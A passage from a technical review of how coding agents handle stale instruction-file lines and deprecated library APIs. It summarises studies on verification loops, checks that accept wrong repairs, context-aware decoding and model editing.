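Claude Code's exceptions also suggest that how instructions enter the context isn't the only influence. It followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about money and configuration, although the lines on those topics arrived in the same message as the rest. Xu and Wu don't explain this. Perhaps the model was less likely to mix conventions where a mismatch could make the program calculate the wrong amount.

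Another complication is that the agents in Mohammadi and colleagues' study followed the standard over the code every time, although they presumably opened both with a tool. The standard was in a file called STYLE.md, which harnesses don't normally load. But the tasks seem to have included an instruction to reread the standard, which would have given it the user's authority, so this isn't a clean counterexample. OpenAI similarly allows users to delegate authority to files that a model reads through tools, and names AGENTS and README files as examples. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the standard because of its authority, its format or the order in which they read the two sources.

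A direct test would use the same stale line in every run and change only how it reaches the agent. In some runs the harness would load it, and in others the agent would come across it in an ordinary file. Neither study made this comparison, but if Xu and Wu's account is right, the line would have much less influence when the agent finds it in a file.

### Three stale lines from real projects

Conventions are a special case, because code that follows an outdated one may still run. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied lines that lead to something that no longer exists. They looked for real stale instructions in active repositories and chose one of each of three kinds:

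- **A test command** in pyflow, a framework for analysing Python programs. The tests had moved to another folder.
- **A procedure** in aghub, a Rust project, for adding a component. The folder it named had moved to a separate package.
- **A code location** in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models. The code had moved to another file.

All three lines had survived later edits to their files. The one in cog had survived 13.

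The researchers planted small bugs in the projects and asked Claude Code to fix them, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each of 22 bugs, they kept the code and task the same and either left the stale instruction in place, corrected it or removed it. They ran every combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

The pyflow case shows how an outdated line can mislead an agent without affecting the result. AGENTS.md gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running one group of tests, but the developers had moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026. In one task, the researchers reversed a condition in the code so that a test failed. Sonnet found and fixed the bug in three steps (a search, a read and an edit), whichever version of the line it had.

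The runs differed only when the agent checked its work. With the stale line, it ran the documented command, but pytest couldn't find the folder and ran no tests. The agent had also sent the output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. A shell normally reports whether the last program in such a chain succeeded. Since `tail` had worked, the shell reported success, although the output showed that no tests had run. The agent needed three attempts in total to test its fix, compared with one with the corrected line and two with the line removed.

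In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check after the fix ran no tests. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The researchers treat this difference as exploratory because it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They found no clear difference for Haiku, whose runs varied too much, or in the other two projects.

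The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, with or without the stale line, so a benchmark that counted only successful fixes would have missed the problem. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical code changes.

### Why the task decides whether a stale line matters

The table shows how many runs used the outdated path under each condition.

| Line | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
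|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

All three lines were in the context from the start, so loading can't explain the differences. The differences came from whether the work led the agent to what the line described. Every pyflow fix ended with running the tests, and the loaded file supplied a command for that. None of the cog tasks needed the file that the stale line named. The agents usually learned the right location from the bug report, a directory listing or a failing test within two calls, and they had no reason to consult the line.

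The aghub tasks show this within a single project. Some bug reports mentioned only the general area, such as agent descriptors, while others named the faulty function. With the vague reports, Haiku went to the outdated folder in all 20 runs and Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the function, Haiku went there in 4 of 20 runs, because it searched for the function by name. Sonnet still went there in 12 of 20, although the report also gave the function's current module. A stale line therefore matters most when the agent has no other starting point, but it can sometimes override better information.

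With only three projects, the researchers can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the kind of instruction. An outdated code location might mislead agents in a task that required them to use it. The bugs were also small, and harder tasks might give a stale line more chances to cause errors.

Over many sessions, the cost of a line is roughly

total cost ≈ sessions × share of sessions that reach the line × extra work each time

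If two extra calls were typical, 200 sessions that each ran the pyflow tests would waste about 400 calls, while a session that never ran them would waste none. Mehtiyev and colleagues measured the extra work but not how often ordinary sessions reach outdated lines. They suggest that maintainers with little time should check test commands first, because most tasks use them.

Agents work around the outdated line and leave it in place. In the 133 runs that used an outdated path, the agents reached the right place 130 times, usually after a search. Only 21 final replies mentioned the mismatch, and none recommended correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the user had asked only for a bug fix, but the next session would start with the same error.

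Deleting the stale line was less effective than correcting it. In aghub, agents without the line still guessed the old folder in 20 runs, apparently from the structure of the code. In pyflow, Sonnet used 7.8 calls without the line, the same number as when the stale line was present, because it had to work out the test command itself.

A stale note about `scipy.histogram` would likewise matter only in a session that needed a histogram. If the installed SciPy no longer had the function, the agent would probably recover from the error, as it did in pyflow. If the function was only deprecated, the agent could follow the old advice without anyone noticing, as with a stale convention.

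### Familiar conventions and unfamiliar APIs

The high rates of compliance in these studies don't show that agents can use new documentation correctly. The models had already learned `print`, `logging`, whole-cent arithmetic and `pytest` in training, so the file only had to specify which option to use. Documentation for a new API also has to explain how to use it. Ashik and colleagues found that older models often adopted a documented update but wrote code that didn't run.

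Mohammadi and colleagues came closer to testing this in a separate experiment with four invented libraries. Models had to convert code from version 1 of a library to version 2 without tools. In 154 trials without the migration rules, the models met none of the 12 requirements. In 300 trials with the change log and source files in the prompt, they met at least nine requirements 299 times and all 12 213 times. The scoring mainly checked for particular text in the output, so code that copied the new names but didn't work properly could have scored well.

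The models had not learned an old version of these libraries. Results were much worse when the researchers changed names in Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data. With five names changed, the models used only the supplied new name in 30 per cent of cases. With ten changed, this fell to 18 per cent, and in another 35 per cent of cases they used both the old name and the new one. The two experiments differed in other ways, so old knowledge may not account for the whole gap. But we would expect the models to mix old and new names if the documentation had only partly displaced what they learned in training.

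## Checking the code against the installed library, and changing the model

The corrections described so far put text in the context and depend on the model following it. An agent can also run its code against the installed library to check whether a call works, regardless of what the documentation or training data contained. Other methods change the model itself, by adjusting how it chooses each token or by editing its weights.

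### A removed function and a changed default

The agent first has to find out which version it is working with. In a Python project it can print `scipy.__version__`, as long as it does so in the project's own environment, since another copy of Python on the same computer may have a different SciPy. Suppose the answer is 1.13.0 and the agent writes `scipy.histogram(data)` anyway:

1. The agent runs the script, and Python stops with an error that the module `scipy` has no attribute `histogram`.
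2. The harness adds the error to the context. The message doesn't name a replacement, so the model has to recall `numpy.histogram` from training or search the release notes.
3. The agent changes the call and runs the script again.
4. The agent checks the result on a few numbers that are easy to sort into bins by hand.

This loop adds new evidence to the context, unlike self-reflection, in which the model only rereads its code. A type checker can find the missing function without running the program if it has type information for the library, and a compiler does the same in languages such as Rust. If the function is only deprecated, the developer can make the old call fail too by setting Python to treat deprecation warnings as errors.

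A changed default can break a program without producing an error for the loop to catch. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, raised the default value of its `Buffer.poolSize` setting from 8,192 to 65,536 bytes between versions 20 and 24. Suppose a program uses this setting to split uploads into pieces, and the receiving server rejects any piece over 10,000 bytes. After the upgrade, the program still starts, and a type checker finds nothing wrong because the setting's name and type haven't changed. A test with a 5,000-byte file also passes, since the file fits in one piece under either default. But a 100,000-byte file that used to go out in 13 pieces now goes out in two, both too large for the server.

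The agent can easily fix this by writing 8,192 into the program, but no error prompts it to do so. Comparing the program's output on both versions of Node.js would reveal the problem only if the input were large enough to make the outputs differ, and the release note is the obvious place to learn that input size matters. The new default for `atol` in SciPy's solvers is the same kind of change.

### Repairs that pass the check and are still wrong

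*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often wrong repairs pass a test. It used 73 small tasks, 66 of them affected by 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite's command-line program. Each task had a requirement, an old program that met it on the old version of the software, and extracts from the release notes. A repair was correct if it met the requirement and matched the old program's results on hidden inputs.

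In the main experiment, a repair was a choice among code fragments the researchers had prepared. This setup is artificial, but it let them run every possible repair for 52 of the affected tasks and count how many wrong repairs a check would accept.

The researchers varied the inputs used in the check. The simplest version used ordinary inputs and accepted 41.0 per cent of the wrong repairs. Adding one input written from the release note to exercise the change, like the large file above, reduced this to 6.5 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, write up to three inputs from the release note without seeing the program. With those inputs instead, the check accepted 7.0 per cent. All three versions rejected only about 1 per cent of correct repairs.

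With ordinary inputs, the check accepted 57.1 per cent of wrong repairs for silent changes. It still accepted 29.7 per cent for changes that raise an error, because a repair can remove the error but return the wrong result. An agent that stops as soon as the error disappears can make this mistake.

The 41 per cent depends on which wrong fragments are on the menu, so it is not the rate at which models fail. When the researchers enlarged the menu from 405 fragments to 1,491, the figure dropped to 27.8 per cent, and the release-note input reduced it to 4.5 per cent. They then added fragments chosen because their output matched the old program's on ordinary inputs. Of 297 wrong programs built from these, 31 passed even with the release-note input, for example because a limit was slightly off. Only 10 of those 31 also passed GPT-5.6-luna's inputs.

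The researchers also had four models choose repairs. Each model saw the release notes and the check's inputs, and could revise its repair once if the check failed. The table gives the number of wrong repairs accepted in 456 attempts.

| Model | No check | Ordinary inputs | Plus the model's own tests | Plus the release-note input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45 | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 97 | 49 | 30 | 7 |
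| gpt-oss-20b | 111 | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 182 | 98 | 80 | 24 |

The last column reflects both better repairs and a stricter check, because the models had the extra input while they worked. The reductions in that column are statistically significant for every model except GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes to begin with. None of the reductions from the models' own tests is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

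A later experiment separated the two effects. Three of the models wrote whole programs without seeing the extra input, and the researchers checked the wrong programs that had run cleanly. Adding the release-note input cut the share of these wrong programs that was accepted from 51.7 to 11.4 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3 to 11.3 per cent for qwen3.6, but only from 71.3 to 48.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. The figure for GPT-5.6-luna is imprecise because only 23 of its 199 programs that ran were wrong, but a stronger model's rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

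The models also had to predict the output of each of their own tests, and they were often wrong. Relying on these predictions would have meant rejecting 61 of gpt-oss-20b's 94 correct programs and 23 of GPT-5.6-luna's 176. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their own checks by running the old program on the old version and using its output as the expected answer. An agent can do the same if it still has access to the old version.

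The release notes made little difference to the choice of repair. GPT-5.6-luna's first repair was correct in 53 of the 66 affected tasks without the notes and 52 with them. Only Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, clearly did better with the notes, with correct first repairs rising from 27 to 33. The prompt already contained the old program and a menu of fragments, so these results are weak evidence about writing code for an unfamiliar API. In these tasks, the notes helped more with deciding what to test than with choosing a repair.

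The researchers wrote both the release-note inputs and the hidden ones, so the two may resemble each other more than a developer's tests would. Inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, which lacked that advantage, worked nearly as well. The study still fell short of the researchers' own standard for strong evidence, partly because an automated audit flagged the correctness rules in 34 of the 73 tasks. Removing the rules flagged most often changed no verdicts.

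### Migration patterns for Android

Running code on one version can't show whether it works on others. Android apps usually have to support several releases of the operating system, so replacing an old call outright can break an app on older phones. For example, Android's developers replaced `TimePicker.getCurrentHour()` with `getHour()`. A safe update checks the Android version, calls the new function where it exists and keeps the old one for earlier releases.

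Mahmud, Che and Yang (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates*, tested whether describing a typical update pattern helps a model update code that uses a deprecated API. They examined 1,000 deprecated APIs and 4,336 real updates from GitHub, sorted the changes into six categories and wrote a typical pattern for each. They then used two prompts on 156 update tasks. Both prompts named the deprecated API and its replacement and asked for code that would work across Android versions. The second also gave the category and the pattern.

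Supplying the pattern raised the number of correct updates from 139 to 147, or from 89 to 94 per cent. The largest gain was for functions that kept their return type but changed their parameters, where correct updates rose from 50 to 54 out of 55. In the category where a function replaces a stored value or the reverse, the number fell from 19 to 18 out of 23. The pattern matched only 76 per cent of the real updates in that category, compared with more than 93 per cent in the others. A pattern that doesn't fit could have misled the model, but a difference of one task is too small to show that it did.

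The evidence for the overall gain is modest. The model tried each task only once with each prompt, and the researchers judged the code by hand instead of running it. They also don't report how many tasks improved and how many got worse. If nine improved and one got worse, chance would produce a result that one-sided about one time in 50. The evidence would be weaker if more tasks had changed in both directions for the same net gain.

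### Context-aware decoding

A model can have the right notice in its context and still give the old call a slightly higher score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a correction called context-aware decoding, which needs no extra training. For every token, the software runs the model once with the document and once without it, then combines the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with context − a × score without context

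The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 leaves the output unchanged. Here is an example with invented scores and a = 1:

| | New call | Old call | Probability of the new call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | −1 | 2 | 5% |
| With the document | 1.0 | 1.4 | 40% |
| Adjusted | 3 | 0.8 | 90% |

The adjusted scores are 2 × 1.0 − (−1) = 3 for the new call and 2 × 1.4 − 2 = 0.8 for the old one. The document had raised the new call by 2 points and lowered the old call by 0.6, which wasn't quite enough to change the outcome. With a = 1, the method applies the same shifts a second time. In terms of probabilities,

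adjusted probability ∝ P(with context) × (P(with context) ÷ P(without context))ᵃ

so it favours whatever the document made more likely.

Shi and colleagues tested this on questions whose passages had the original answer replaced with a different one, like those of Longpre and colleagues. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6 per cent of the time without the correction and 37.7 per cent with it. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, trained to follow instructions, improved much less, from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent, and its accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent.

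Running the model twice for each token can nearly double the computation. The method also requires the scores from both runs. Tao and Agrawal (2026) point out in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* that commercial services that hide these scores can't support it. Like activation steering, it is therefore unavailable to many developers who use a commercial coding agent.

For an agent, the second run should omit only the migration notice. If it also omitted the project's files, the method would strengthen the influence of any old calls in those files as well as the influence of the notice.

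### When strengthening the context does harm

The correction amplifies every shift that a document causes, including accidental ones. Suppose an irrelevant page lowers the score of the right call from 2.6 to 2.0 and raises the score of a wrong one from 1.2 to 1.8. The right call still scores higher, but with a = 1 the adjusted scores are 1.4 for the right call and 2.4 for the wrong one.

Tao and Agrawal asked a model who played Dumbledore in the Harry Potter films after the first actor died, and supplied a passage that named Michael Gambon. The model answered correctly with or without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor.

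Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested context-aware decoding on six models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. It raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted what the models had learned, but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where the models got wrong 7.1 per cent of the questions they otherwise answered correctly. Doubling the strength of the decoding increased the loss on ordinary passages to 7.7 points.

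Their alternative separates the passage from the instruction to use it. The model runs three times for each token: with the normal prompt, with an instruction to ignore the passage, and with an unrelated passage in place of the real one. The score is then

adjusted score = s + 1.0 × (s − s with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (s − s with an unrelated passage)

where s is the score from the normal prompt. This gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and spoiled 3.7 per cent of right answers.

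Tao and Agrawal instead choose between the two runs for each token. Their method ignores the document when both runs largely agree and the one without it is confident. Otherwise it uses the run with the document, unless that run is also unsure, in which case it mixes the two. It mixed the runs for 1 to 2 per cent of tokens, and removing this step made almost no difference in a small test, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right run. But when Lee and colleagues tested the method on their own data, it beat ordinary output by only about 0.2 points on average. Some of the difference may be because Lee and colleagues drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, while Tao and Agrawal always took the most likely token.

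A 2025 variant gets the correction from other models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, trained one small model to follow the context and another to rely on memory, then used the difference between them to shift a large model's scores:

adjusted score = large model's score + a × (score from the context-following model − score from the memory-following model)

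They used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to adjust models about ten times larger, and graded the results on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives harder conflicts more weight. In one set of questions, ordinary context-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 42.6 to 67.7 but lowered Llama-3-70B's from 38.1 to 37.0. The small models raised the two scores to 89.3 and 66.7. A negative a makes the large model rely more on memory, which could be useful when the document is unreliable.

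Strong settings had a drawback here too. With a = 2, Qwen2.5-72B's average on a general knowledge test fell from 86.5 to 83.1 per cent. The method also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, although OpenAI's service returned scores for only the five most likely tokens. That was probably enough because most of the questions offered just two answers, but in code the correct function name might not be among the five.

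The experiments in these four papers used questions, summaries and famous quotations, so they don't show how well any version of the method would correct an API call.

### Editing the weights

Model editing changes a model's stored knowledge, so the model should write the new call without needing a document in its context. Lin and colleagues tested ten editing methods on three small code models with 1.3 billion to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they collected more than 900 unfinished functions that it consistently completed with a deprecated API, such as `torch.svd` instead of `torch.linalg.svd`, and trained it to produce the replacement.

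The most successful of the ten was AdaLoRA, a version of a technique called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W alone and learns a small addition to it:

new weights = W + B × A

B and A are thin matrices. If W is a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, it contains 4 million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 together contain 32,000. AdaLoRA gives more of the change to the layers that matter most for the task.

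AdaLoRA also altered a lot of unrelated code, so the researchers developed AdaLoRA-L, which edits fewer layers. They measured how strongly each layer affected the prediction of each API, left alone the layers that mattered for all the APIs, and edited those that mattered mainly for the target API. They compared both versions with a simpler method that leaves the weights unchanged. When the model outputs a deprecated name, this method cuts the text at that point, inserts the new name and lets the model continue.

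The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest of the three models. The first three rows show how often it wrote the new API, and the last row shows how often it kept its original API call in unrelated code.

| Test | Before editing | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L | Name replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code | 2.7% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Same code, reworded | 5.1% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
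| Different code, same API | 2.6% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 97.2% |
| Unrelated code | 99.3% | 49.2% | 88.1% | 99.2% |

After an AdaLoRA edit, the model changed its API call in about half of the unrelated cases. The researchers chose unrelated code that looked similar to the edited example, so AdaLoRA may change fewer calls in other unrelated code. It also reduced the three models' general ability. Their scores on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, fell from 46.9 to 36.6 per cent, from 31.1 to 23.7 per cent and from 29.9 to 26.2 per cent. AdaLoRA-L left those scores almost unchanged.

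Lin and colleagues argue that editing teaches a model to use the new API correctly, whereas replacement only changes the name. On the code used for the edit, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole correct line 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for replacement. But on different code that needed the same API, AdaLoRA-L scored 21.4 per cent and replacement 22.8 per cent, and replacement was also ahead for the other two models. Much of editing's apparent advantage may therefore come from memorising the training example. These scores count only exact matches, so a valid call with different arguments is marked wrong.

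AdaLoRA-L takes about four seconds per edit. Qwen2.5-Coder then needs 1.6 seconds for a completion, compared with 3.3 seconds for name replacement, which has to generate code twice. But developers can't edit a closed model's weights themselves, and all three models here were small and open.

The experiment also provides little evidence about releases after the training cutoff, because every API in the test was deprecated before the cutoffs of two of the three models. Six APIs were deprecated after the cutoff of the third, DeepSeek-Coder, and edits to those carried over to different code slightly less well.

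Each edit covers one change from an old API to a new one. When the next release deprecates other functions, someone has to collect new API pairs and examples and train the model again, and small side effects could add up over many edits. A new model has different weights, so it needs its own edits. An edit also affects every project that uses the edited model. If one project needs `torch.linalg.svd` and another must stay on a PyTorch release that doesn't have it, the developer has to keep a separate set of weight changes for each. With documentation, each project only needs its own file.
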